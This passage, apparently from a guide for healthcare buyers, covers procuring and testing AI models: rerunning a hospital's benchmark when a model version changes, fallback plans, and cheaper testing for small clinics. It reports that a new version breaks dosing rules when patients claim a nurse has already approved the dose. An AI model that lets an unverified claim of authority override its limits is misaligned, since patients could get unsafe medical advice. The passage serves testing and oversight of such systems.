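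Six months later, the integrator gives notice that the developer will retire the current model version. The hospital reads the new version's system card to see what has changed, and runs its benchmark on the new version in the first week. The current version breaks the rules on 5 of the 300 questions and the new one on 12, mostly because the new one discusses doses when patients say a nurse has already approved them. The hospital's limit is 6, so the new version fails, even though its system card shows higher scores on public health tests, which may be accurate.

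The integrator has about three weeks left to change the instructions. Because the integrator has seen the cases that failed, the hospital tests the repaired version on 100 new questions as well as the old ones. Some of the new questions mention a nurse's approval. If the repair doesn't work in time, the assistant stays on the old version until that version is retired. After that, the website shows the phone number until a version passes. The hospital should plan for this before the launch, because a buyer without a fallback will be tempted to accept the failing version.

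### A version for small buyers

A clinic with two doctors can't do all of this. It can reduce the risk instead of measuring it, by limiting the assistant to appointments, opening hours and directions, and having it tell patients to phone with any question about medicines. The clinic then only needs to check that the assistant sticks to those subjects. A test of 50 questions, half of them about medicines, would take under an hour to grade. Even if the assistant passes all 50, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, but that matters much less if the typical failure is a wrong bus route than if it is a wrong dose.

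The clinic has little power to negotiate, so it should look for a product that a larger organisation has already tested, and ask for that organisation's name and a contact there. A monthly contract can replace many of the terms above. A clinic that can leave with 30 days' notice doesn't need the right to reject a new version, as long as it reruns its 50 questions often enough to notice a change.

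Small buyers can also share the work. If ten clinics with the same integrator each wrote 30 questions, they would share a set of 300 and could negotiate together for better terms. Each clinic would still have to check its own opening hours, phone numbers and leaflets. GSA could also help by publishing its benchmark scores by subject and product version while keeping the questions secret, which would give small buyers evidence they could never afford to produce themselves.
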